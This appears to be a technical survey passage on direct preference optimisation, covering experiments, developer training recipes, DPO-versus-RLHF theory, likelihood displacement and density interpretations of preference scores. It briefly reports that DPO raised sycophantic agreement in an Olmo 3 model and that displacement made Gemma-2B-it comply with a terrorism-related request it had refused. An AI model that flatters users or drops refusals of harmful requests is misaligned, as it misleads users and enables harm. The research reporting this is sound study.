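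The second experiment used human preferences to train models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each method at its best setting. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The approximate 95% interval is 52% to 64%, but it should probably be wider because two people judged most of the pairs. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

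For dialogue, the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. DPO's replies beat the dataset's preferred replies more often than not, and were about as good as the best of 128 samples chosen by a reward model. The only PPO model they could test did no better than the base model, so this experiment provides little evidence about how DPO compares with reinforcement learning. GPT-4, which judged the replies, also made mistakes. When comparing replies to "what is 7 plus 2", it chose "11" over a rambling DPO reply that correctly gave nine.

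### Where developers use DPO now

According to *WildTrace* (2026), current training recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO after supervised fine-tuning. Several recent reports on openly released models describe this pattern. The Allen Institute for AI placed DPO between the other two stages for its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), and AMD did the same for Instella-MoE. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) lists DPO after supervised fine-tuning for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The much smaller *Limite 1B* (2026) was trained with DPO after distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one.

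Mistral uses an online version of DPO in *Ministral 3* (2026). It follows supervised fine-tuning for the chat models, but for the reasoning models it comes last, after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation. The current policy generates two replies, and a reward model estimates the probability q that the first is better. The loss counts both possible outcomes, weighted by q and 1 − q. If q is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the first reply's implicit score is ln 4 higher than the second's, whereas with an ordinary label the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. The online version worked better than training on a fixed dataset, but it brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also describes using a reward model to build preference pairs for writing tasks.

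Many of the pairs no longer record anyone's preference. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the preferred reply always came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Ettinger and colleagues found that the contrast between the two was essential. Further training to imitate the stronger model's replies lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs containing those replies raised it to 72.9. They also tested the order of the stages, with one run for each combination:

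| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 |
| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

They use no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning stage and describe leaving it out as common practice. Some developers therefore no longer do reinforcement learning with the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

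Pairs like these can also teach unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and that the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to a lower rate than training only on the strong-against-weak pairs.

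DPO lowered Instella-MoE's accuracy at first. The model sends each token to a few of its 64 specialised subnetworks, and a balancing mechanism spreads the work among them. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues found in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) that during DPO this mechanism changed the top-ranked subnetwork for 54% of tokens. Switching the mechanism off reduced the figure to 5%, and DPO then improved the replies without harming reasoning.

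The reported values of beta are hard to compare, and a larger value does not always mean a heavier penalty. *Index SLM Technical Report* gives 0.1 and *Limite 1B* gives 5, but *Limite 1B* averages the log-ratio over a reply's tokens, to avoid favouring replies of a particular length, while the derivation requires the sum. For a reply of 500 tokens, a beta of 5 on the average is the same as 0.01 on the sum.

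NVIDIA has used DPO for narrower purposes. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes repeated rounds of DPO in a separate branch of training to improve the model's use of software tools. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports experiments in which about 50,000 preference samples reduced calls to nonexistent tools. But the reinforcement learning phase in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) ends with training on human feedback and includes no DPO stage. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of the leading proprietary models disclose little about their training methods, so it is unclear how widely those developers use DPO.

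## When direct preference optimisation and reward learning give different results

According to the derivation, DPO ends at the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising it with reinforcement learning. This conclusion depends on several premises:

- No preference is certain, so for every pair judges would sometimes choose the other output.
- The policy can represent the optimal distribution.
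- The comparisons cover the outputs that matter.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth premise, that the optimal policy must be more likely to produce the preferred output than the rejected one. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the longer route through a reward model.) Real training rarely meets all four premises.

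### Preferences that look certain

Suppose judges compare A with C thirty times and choose A every time. No finite scores fit this record exactly, so DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the log-ratios of A and C. Beta multiplies this gap but doesn't limit it, so if training continued indefinitely, the probability of C would go to zero however large beta was.

Most preference datasets make every preference look unanimous, because a pair judged only once gives the same data whether 80% or 100% of judges would have made that choice.

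A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same problem, but its scores are finite when its training stops, and reinforcement learning then applies the KL penalty to those scores. If the model scores A 2 points above C, the optimal policy with beta at 1 multiplies A's odds against C by e², or about 7.4, and further reinforcement learning doesn't raise that figure. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation, which DPO removes.

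Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to deal with this. IPO maximises

average of P(y beats y′) − β KL(p‖p_ref)

where y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed distribution of opponents. Reinforcement learning on Bradley-Terry scores in effect maximises average log-odds instead, and log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability, so under IPO it justifies very little movement away from the reference model.

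As with DPO, the objective leads to a loss on the pairs themselves:

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the log-ratio of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. The square penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. If judges choose the first of two outputs with probability p, the average loss is lowest when h = (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares this with DPO for β = 0.1.

| Probability of choosing the first output | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
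|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 5.0 |

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small simulated experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. IPO has done less well with full-sized language models. When Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its length-corrected win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 20.4% with IPO and 25.1% with DPO.

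### Training on ties

Ties are direct evidence that a preference is uncertain. If judges are evenly split between two outputs, the optimal policy should keep the same odds between them as the reference model.

Chen and colleagues built this into DPO using the two tie formulas described earlier. In the Rao-Kupper version, with d as the difference between the implicit scores,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(d − α)

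P(tie) = (e²ᵅ − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α)

With α set to ln 3, equally good outputs tie half the time. Suppose training has given two tied outputs scores that differ by 2. If the dataset labels the higher-scoring output as the winner, ordinary DPO widens the difference with a weight of 0.12, while the tie formula, which treats the pair as a tie, narrows it with a weight of 0.67.

For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The two versions with the furthest scores formed a clear preference pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties kept the policy closer to the reference model, even under ordinary DPO. The effect was strongest in translation, where half the pairs were ties, and weaker in summarisation, where about 15% were. Only ordinary DPO also lost quality, as described earlier. *TODO* (2024) also uses Rao and Kupper's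 work to build a preference method that handles ties.

### Policies that cannot express the true scores

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any distribution over outputs. A real policy is a neural network with a fixed number of parameters, so changing one output's probability also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses this case. Among the scoring functions that the policy can express, DPO finds the one whose predicted choices are closest to the judges' real ones, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. If the true scores are among those functions, DPO recovers them. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, meaning that it fits a family of models that doesn't contain the true one, and the result depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

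Their example has three answers, here called D, E and F, with true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the answers in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore make D more likely only by making E less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and supply unlimited comparisons, but nearly all of them are between D and F. Since judges prefer D to F, DPO raises θ, and the best answer becomes the rarest. With beta at 1, the figures are:

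| Policy | D | E | F | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons D–F | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons D–E | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true scores | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

A separate reward model avoids this because it has its own parameters. It can learn all three scores if the data include enough of the rarer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the best compromise the policy can represent. If the scores are correct, the trained policy's average score can't be lower than the reference model's.

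A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, so the example doesn't show how large the error is in practice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives a reassuring case, in which judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and the available scoring functions include the true one. The best available function then does as well on every pair as a separate fit to that pair would.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit score of each training output, to account for the part of the true score that the policy can't represent. A penalty keeps these numbers from accounting for anything that would change the policy that reinforcement learning would produce.

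### The loss constrains only differences

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.10. After training, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.01. Their log-ratios are ln 0.5 and ln 0.1, which differ by ln 5, or 1.609. With beta at 1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.182, although the policy is now half as likely to give the preferred answer. The total probability of all other outputs has risen from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss does not depend on what those outputs are. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.09 would give the same loss.

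Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can happen in a single training step. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small step in the direction g₊ − g₋ changes the gap between the log-probabilities in proportion to |g₊ − g₋|², which is never negative. But it changes the preferred answer's own log-probability in proportion to

|g₊|² − g₊·g₋

The preferred answer's log-probability falls if g₊ and g₋, the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, point in similar directions and g₋ is sufficiently larger. For example, with g₊ = (1, 0) and g₋ = (2, 1), the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected answer's by 3. A policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer wouldn't have this problem, because a small step on one pair would always make the preferred answer more likely.

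A fall in the preferred answer's probability isn't always a mistake. If the reference model had produced answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimal policy with beta at 1 would produce them with probabilities of 0.714, 0.214 and 0.071. Judges prefer B to C, but both should become rarer because A is better than either. Displacement is harmful when the probability goes to outputs that judges would like less.

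### Experiments on displacement

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares training on one pair with training on many. One training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, and barely affected unrelated responses. But it also made responses similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. In a larger dataset, these side effects overlap, and the paper suggests that they may be why preferred responses become less likely.

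Other studies also link displacement to pairs of similar responses. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), displacement can occur even with single-token responses, shifting probability to undesirable outputs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies in which DPO tended to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and seeks to remedy this with measures of distance other than the KL divergence.

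*ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit scores while training a model that answers questions about images. The preferred answers' scores rose briefly, then fell steadily after about 1,000 steps, while the rejected answers' scores fell further. The gap therefore widened mostly while both answers were becoming less likely.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarises the clearest example of harm, which comes from work by Noam Razin and colleagues. The model Gemma-2B-it initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO training it complied, because displacement had moved probability away from refusals.

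### An energy-based alternative

Preference data do not determine the score of an output that nobody has compared with another. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, argue that this undermines DPO in particular. A prompt has infinitely many possible replies, but a dataset usually contains only two of them, so many different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning would reach only one of these policies.

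One test of DPO's implicit score used replies taken from other prompts. Such a reply is almost never a good answer, so it should score far below an ordinary rejected reply. After DPO training, its score was not substantially lower.

Their alternative, the Infinite Preference Model, gives the probability that judges would prefer a reply to every other possible reply:

P(y is best) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

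The sum runs over all replies, as in Luce's rule for choosing from a full set. The model is called "energy-based" because physicists use the same formula with energy in place of −r. Because the sum includes every reply, the model has a single best fit, which matches the optimal policy. Nobody can compute the sum, so Hong and colleagues approximate it with the preferred reply, the rejected reply and some replies to other prompts. Without the replies to other prompts, their loss is the same as DPO's.

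The earlier example shows what the extra replies add. Suppose there are two mismatched replies whose probabilities stay the same while the preferred and rejected answers fall to 0.05 and 0.01. With beta at 1, the loss starts at −ln(1/4), or 1.39. It ends at

−ln [0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 1 + 1)] = 1.65

so this loss rises where the DPO loss fell. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.09 would lower it to 0.50.

Hong and colleagues report consistently better benchmark results than DPO. But the guarantee of a single best fit applies to the full sum. Mismatched replies are easy to recognise as wrong, so they provide little protection if probability moves to plausible but harmful replies to the right prompt. Coverage alone is also not enough. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO went wrong even though the reference model gave every answer a probability of one third.

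### Must the optimal policy favour the preferred answer?

The fourth premise, from Yang and colleagues, concerns the starting point of training. The formula for the optimal policy implies that

ln [p_opt(y₊|x) / p_opt(y₋|x)] = ln [p_ref(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₋|x)] + [r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)] / β

If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative and the optimal policy favours that answer too. This is why C remained more probable than A in the running example with beta at 2, even though judges choose A over C four times out of five.

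Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens. The running example is a counterexample to the "only if". Trained on its 90 comparisons with beta at 2, DPO would reach the same policy that reinforcement learning reaches with the correct scores, even though that policy favours C. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the derivation's algebra holds whichever answer the optimal policy favours. Their proof gives a different result because it assumes that judges always choose the same answer in each pair. Under that assumption, DPO widens the gap without limit whichever answer the reference model favours, so the difference is caused by the apparent certainty of the labels.

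A policy can reach a low DPO loss by improving on the reference model, yet still be more likely to produce the rejected answer than the preferred one. Training on a pair also slows as the policy improves on it, because the pair's weight in the gradient falls. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model's log-probability is 47 lower for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, the weight starts at 0.5. It has fallen to about 0.009 by the time the policy is equally likely to produce either answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes a similar point about IPO, which aims for the reference model's log-odds plus a fixed margin and so can reach zero loss while the policy still favours the rejected answer.

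Yang and colleagues found that the optimal policy would favour the rejected answer in 45.5% of the pairs they used to train the Llama 3 model. This is close to the figure expected if the relative probabilities the reference model assigns to two texts had little to do with their quality. For example, a long reply has a lower probability than a short one because it has more tokens.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for favouring the preferred answer to the reinforcement learning objective. In the loss, this becomes a margin that the difference in implicit scores has to overcome:

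L = −ln σ(βh − γ [1/p_ref(y₊|x) + 1/p_ref(y₋|x)])

where γ sets the strength. Taken literally, the margin would be astronomically large for a reply of several hundred tokens, so the experiments, which used a γ of 0.25, presumably rescaled the probabilities.

CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, it scored 32.6% against 28.9%, with 90% intervals of about two points either way. The difference was much larger when the researchers first made the reference model worse by training it on rejected replies. When they used 20% of the dataset for this, CPO reached 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 17.2%. CPO therefore seems useful when the starting model is poor. However, it does not restore the equivalence, because it aims for a different policy from the one that RLHF defines as optimal.

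### Judging methods by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, start from how people evaluate the finished generator. They require an evaluation to give a higher value to outputs that judges prefer and to weight each output by how often the generator produces it. They prove that only win rates against a chosen opponent, and versions of them that first rescale the preference probabilities, meet both requirements. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a generator's average Bradley-Terry score is one of these rescaled versions.

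DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF, but a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. In the displacement example, the win rate would fall if the 0.94 went to bad answers. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a policy by measuring win rates instead of the DPO loss.

They also analyse supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which has a more basic limit. In the running example, a model that imitates the preferred answers would beat the reference model 53% of the time. The optimal policy with beta at 1 would beat it 57% of the time, and always answering A would beat it 70% of the time.

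Reinforcement learning on a win rate has neither weakness in theory, but it did worse than expected in their experiments. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two dialogue datasets, which they relabelled with a trained judge so that they knew the true preference probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO with larger values of beta performed about as predicted, but RLHF fell well short of its predicted performance.

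Errors in the reward model weren't the main reason. On Anthropic's dataset, RLHF won 55% to 70% of comparisons with a learned reward model, depending on beta, and 42% to 55% with the judge's exact probabilities in its place. Across all the versions of reinforcement learning tested, the best predictor of the win rate was how well training had optimised its own objective. Direct preference optimisation and reward learning can therefore give different results even when the premises hold, because training may not reach the optimum. These results come from one reinforcement learning algorithm on a small model, and better-tuned training might reverse them.

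### Fresh pairs and added likelihood terms

Many objections to DPO apply mainly to training on a fixed dataset. If the current policy generates each new batch of pairs, bad outputs that have gained probability appear in those pairs, where judges can reject them. In the displacement example, such outputs would make up 94% of the next batch. Mistral, as noted earlier, found that its online version of DPO worked better than training on fixed pairs. An approximation that needs fewer resources gives more weight to existing pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. Hong and colleagues describe it as the most effective modification of DPO up to 2024.

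*Design considerations in offline preference-based RL* accepts that methods using a fixed dataset can't in general match the best policy available to online training, and measures them against a weaker benchmark. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower loss can accompany a lower win rate even when all the pairs come from the current policy. Repeated sampling can also create a self-reinforcing loop, because the policy determines which outputs judges see next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this loop using IPO, whose optimal policy depends explicitly on the opponents sampled.

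DPO-positive, or DPOP, penalises displacement directly. It adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer's probability falls below its starting value, so the fall from 0.10 to 0.05 would raise the loss. *ACPO* instead applies most of the optimisation pressure to the rejected answer, and in its experiments the preferred answers' scores rose and then stayed steady. IPO doesn't help with displacement because, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, it also controls only the ratio between the two answers.

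Gopalan and colleagues compared several of these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table shows the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after training on general chatbot preferences or on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself.

| Method | Trained on chatbot preferences | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
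| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The choice of method mattered more when the training data differed from the test. After training on chatbot preferences, DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten MMLU-Pro subjects reported, including history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. In a separate test of whether three models gave the better of two answers the higher probability, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model and data, and DPOP beat it in eight. Because MMLU-Pro questions have correct answers, accuracy on them is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on matters of taste or value.

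## What probability density a preference score represents

DPO expresses scores as ratios of probabilities, which raises the question of whether any preference score can be read as a probability. Many papers read scores this way and describe preference training as learning the distribution of outputs that people prefer. That phrase can refer to at least four quantities, which differ even when there are only three possible answers.

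### Four quantities from 90 comparisons

The running example's 90 comparisons of answers A, B and C give different numbers for each quantity.

- The judge's implied distribution is the strengths 4, 2 and 1 divided by their sum. Under Luce's rule, these are the probabilities of choosing each answer from all three.
- The distribution of winners is each answer's share of the 90 wins.
- The winner-to-loser ratio is an answer's share of the wins divided by its share of the losses. These ratios need not add up to 1.
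- The DPO policy also depends on beta, here 1, and on the reference model, which produces the answers with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's implied distribution | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Distribution of winners | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Winner-to-loser ratio | 2.75 | 1 | 0.36 |
| DPO policy | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

The second and third rows depend on which pairs the judges see. Suppose both answers in each pair come from the reference model, so that some pairs contain the same answer twice. C is then the most common winner because it appears so often, with 39% of wins against 33% for B and 28% for A. A model trained to imitate the winners would give C, the worst answer, most often. The winner-to-loser ratios change too, to 2.33 for A, 1.22 for B and 0.64 for C. The fitted strengths would still be 4 : 2 : 1, and DPO would still reach the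 same policy.

### The distribution a judge's choices imply

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, study the first row of the table. They assume that a judge has an implicit distribution over outputs, p_judge, and chooses by Luce's ratio rule, with these probabilities as the strengths. Their first theorem states that if any two outputs might appear together in a comparison, the reward model with the lowest possible loss satisfies

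exp(r(y)) ∝ p_judge(y)

The loss is lowest when the predicted odds match the judge's odds for every pair. Those odds fix the ratio between any two values of exp(r), and the ratios determine the whole distribution because probabilities must add up to 1.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested this on a simulated judge whose distribution over the numbers from −10 to 10 had two peaks. After 32,768 comparisons, a small network's exponentiated scores reproduced both peaks. The theorem requires a single judge, and the method failed when they pooled comparisons from two simulated judges, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee.

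DPO leads to a different distribution. Putting p_judge in place of the strengths in the formula for the optimal policy gives

p_opt(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × p_judge(y)^(1/β)

With beta at 1, this is the last row of the table. No value of beta makes the policy match p_judge exactly in this example. A beta of 0.6 comes close, but smaller values overshoot, and as beta approaches zero, the probability that the policy gives answer A approaches 1. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a variant whose optimum is p_ref^(1−α) × p_judge^α, which moves from the reference model to the judge's distribution as α goes from 0 to 1.

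*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO's optimum using the odds between pairs of outputs, without referring to a judge's distribution. It then derives a family of other losses with the same optimum. These losses weight errors differently during training, so they can produce different policies in practice.

The implied distribution itself depends on an assumption about how the judge chooses. Dumoulin and colleagues' second theorem covers judges whose scores have the form

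f(y) ln p_judge(y) + g(y)

where f is positive. If the policy's scores have the same form, with the same f and g, the best fit makes the policy equal to p_judge. Luce's rule has f = 1 and g = 0. DPO has f = β and g = −β ln p_ref(y), which would describe a judge who rewards improvement over what the reference model already tends to produce.

If such a judge has the same distribution as the DPO policy (0.421, 0.316 and 0.263) and beta is 1, the judge's odds for A over B are (0.421/0.2) / (0.316/0.3), or 2. The other odds also match those in the example. This judge and a Luce judge with 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 therefore fit the 90 comparisons equally well, and more comparisons would not distinguish between them.

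### Why a judge modelled on long texts prefers short ones

Treating strengths as probabilities can give strange results for text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as p_judge. When this simulated judge compared sentences of at most 20 tokens with sentences of at least 30, it preferred the short ones about 97% of the time, even though the model would almost never generate a sentence that short.

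This happens because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.2 and the model has only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping after 15 tokens, a particular 15-token sentence is still about 100 million times as probable as a particular 35-token sentence. The model writes long sentences because there are so many of them, but Luce's rule compares only two sentences at a time.

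Dumoulin and colleagues suggest dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens before applying the rule. The simulated judge then preferred the short sentences only about 5% of the time. They also note that people in real datasets tend to slightly favour longer replies.

The opposite problem arises with a judge who does not care about length and so gives equally good short and long texts the same strength. There are far more good long texts than good short ones. If each additional token only doubled the number of good texts, 100 more tokens would multiply it by about 10³⁰. The judge's implied distribution would therefore put almost all its probability on texts near the maximum length, even though the judge does not prefer them.

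### When the score is a ratio of winners to losers

The winner-to-loser ratio comes from the dataset and requires no theory of the judge. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine when its logarithm is the Bradley-Terry score. Let P(y, y′) be the share of the data in which y wins and y′ loses. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the preferences exactly if and only if there is a positive function h for which

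P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair in the data. In the running example, h is the strength. No such function exists for the 20–10 cycle.

One way to meet this condition is to draw the winner from a distribution p₊ and the loser independently from another distribution p₋. Then P(y, y′) = p₊(y) p₋(y′), and the score is

r(y) = ln [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

The table shows a dataset of 21 pairs with this property.

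| Winner | Loser A | Loser B | Loser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A beats B 4–2, B beats C 2–1 and A beats C 4–1, so the odds are the same as in the running example. Including the third of pairs that contain the same answer twice, A, B and C win 12, 6 and 3 times and lose 7 times each, so their win-to-loss ratios are also in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1. Such pairs would almost never occur with long texts.

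When a judge chooses between two outputs, the winner and loser are usually not independent, because whether an output wins depends on the one it is compared with. In the 90 real comparisons, using the ratios 2.75, 1 and 0.36 as strengths would imply odds of 2.75 for A over B and about 7.6 for A over C, but the observed odds were 2 and 4.

The ratio is an answer's wins divided by its losses, so it depends on the opponents. Suppose judges also compare B with a very poor answer 300 times, and B wins 290. B now has 320 wins and 40 losses, a ratio of 8, while A's ratio is still 2.75. The ratio therefore ranks B above A, even though the judges still prefer A to B by 2 to 1. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model avoids this mistake because it takes into account which answer each win was against.

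Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can make winners and losers independent by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. Olmo 3's preference pairs, with a large model's replies preferred to a much smaller one's, come close to this design. If each model generates its reply independently and developers do not filter the pairs, the ideal score is

r(x, y) = ln [p_large(y|x) / p_small(y|x)]

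and DPO aims for a policy proportional to p_ref × (p_large/p_small)^(1/β). The score measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given reply. It reflects what people like only to the extent that they prefer the kinds of reply that distinguish the large model from the small one.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no Bradley-Terry model matches the preferences, the fitted model minimises the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and its own, weighted by how often each pair appears. For the 20–10 cycle, the fitted strengths are equal only when judges compare all three pairs equally often. With 300 comparisons each for A–B and B–C but only 30 for C–A, the strengths are about 2.8 : 1.7 : 1, with A first. If A–B is the rare pair instead, B comes first and A last. The ranking in this example depends entirely on how many comparisons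 of each pair the developer collected. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* similarly warns that although some training objectives have an optimum that does not depend on sampling when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, this result does not hold for preferences in general.

Even when the model is correct, the choice of losing outputs affects how much data it needs. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations with 16 items, accuracy was poor when almost all the losers were very bad or almost all were very good, because the comparisons linked the items too weakly. Stronger links did not guarantee good accuracy and could not compensate for very small differences in score.

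### Recovering the judge's density from the winners

For continuous outputs, a generator can learn the density of the winners directly, but that density will be flatter than the judge's. The table at the start shows the same effect, where A is four times as strong as C but only 2.75 times as common among the winners. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) shows how to correct for this. "Score" in the title means the gradient of a log-density.

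Suppose that the candidates are spread evenly over the space and that the judge follows Luce's rule. The density of winners at x is then proportional to the average of P, the probability that x beats a randomly chosen opponent. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

∇ln p_judge(x) = τ(x) ∇ln p₊(x)

τ(x) = average of P / average of P(1 − P)

The two gradients point in the same direction, and multiplying the winners' gradient by τ gives the other. τ is 2 if x has an even chance against every opponent, and 20 if x beats every opponent 95% of the time. The density of winners is flattest around the best outputs because they already win nearly every comparison, so further improvement hardly changes how often they win.

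The method trains a diffusion model on the comparisons to learn the gradient for the winners. A Bradley-Terry network estimates P and therefore τ. The method then generates samples using Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves points a little way along the corrected gradient and adds random noise.

Mikkola and colleagues tested their method with simulated judges and 1,000 comparisons per dimension. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn the estimate into the true density. The table compares their method with the only earlier one for this task.

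| True density | Earlier method | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2 dimensions | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Bell curve, 4 dimensions | 6.12 | 1.49 |
| Several bell curves, 10 dimensions | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Bell curve, 16 dimensions | 5.50 | 4.99 |

The advantage was large in low dimensions but mostly disappeared in higher ones. In another experiment, the language model Claude 3 Haiku answered 220 questions about which of two sets of housing figures was more plausible for California. The estimated distributions resembled the real data, although with so few comparisons the method tended to produce bell-shaped curves.

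These tests involve far fewer dimensions than image generation, where even the latents of the first Stable Diffusion models have 16,384. Mikkola and colleagues also warn that recovering the judge's density becomes nearly impossible when it occupies a much smaller region than the candidates do.

The method also requires knowing how noisy the judge is. Suppose one judge has an implied distribution over A, B and C proportional to 4 : 2 : 1 and follows Luce's rule. Another has a distribution proportional to 16 : 4 : 1 but is twice as noisy, which halves the effect of differences in log-probability on their choices. The two judges choose with identical probabilities, yet A has a probability of 57% in the first distribution and 76% in the second. The simulated judges had a known noise level, but for real people it would have to be assumed or inferred from other evidence.

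### Sampling by letting the winner stay

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) describes a way to sample from the judge's distribution without fitting any scores. The judge compares the current item with a randomly proposed challenger, and the winner becomes the current item for the next comparison. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a standard family of sampling algorithms that take random steps of this kind. Barker's version accepts a challenger with exactly the probability in Luce's rule, so a person who follows that rule can carry out the step.

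In the running example, suppose the challenger is equally likely to be either of the other two answers. In the long run, A is the current answer 4/7 of the time, B 2/7 and C 1/7. At those proportions, moves from A to B are as common as moves from B to A, because 4/7 × 1/3 = 2/7 × 2/3, and the same is true of the other pairs. A's share of 4/7 matches its implied probability of 57%, although A wins only 49% of all comparisons when the three pairs appear equally often.

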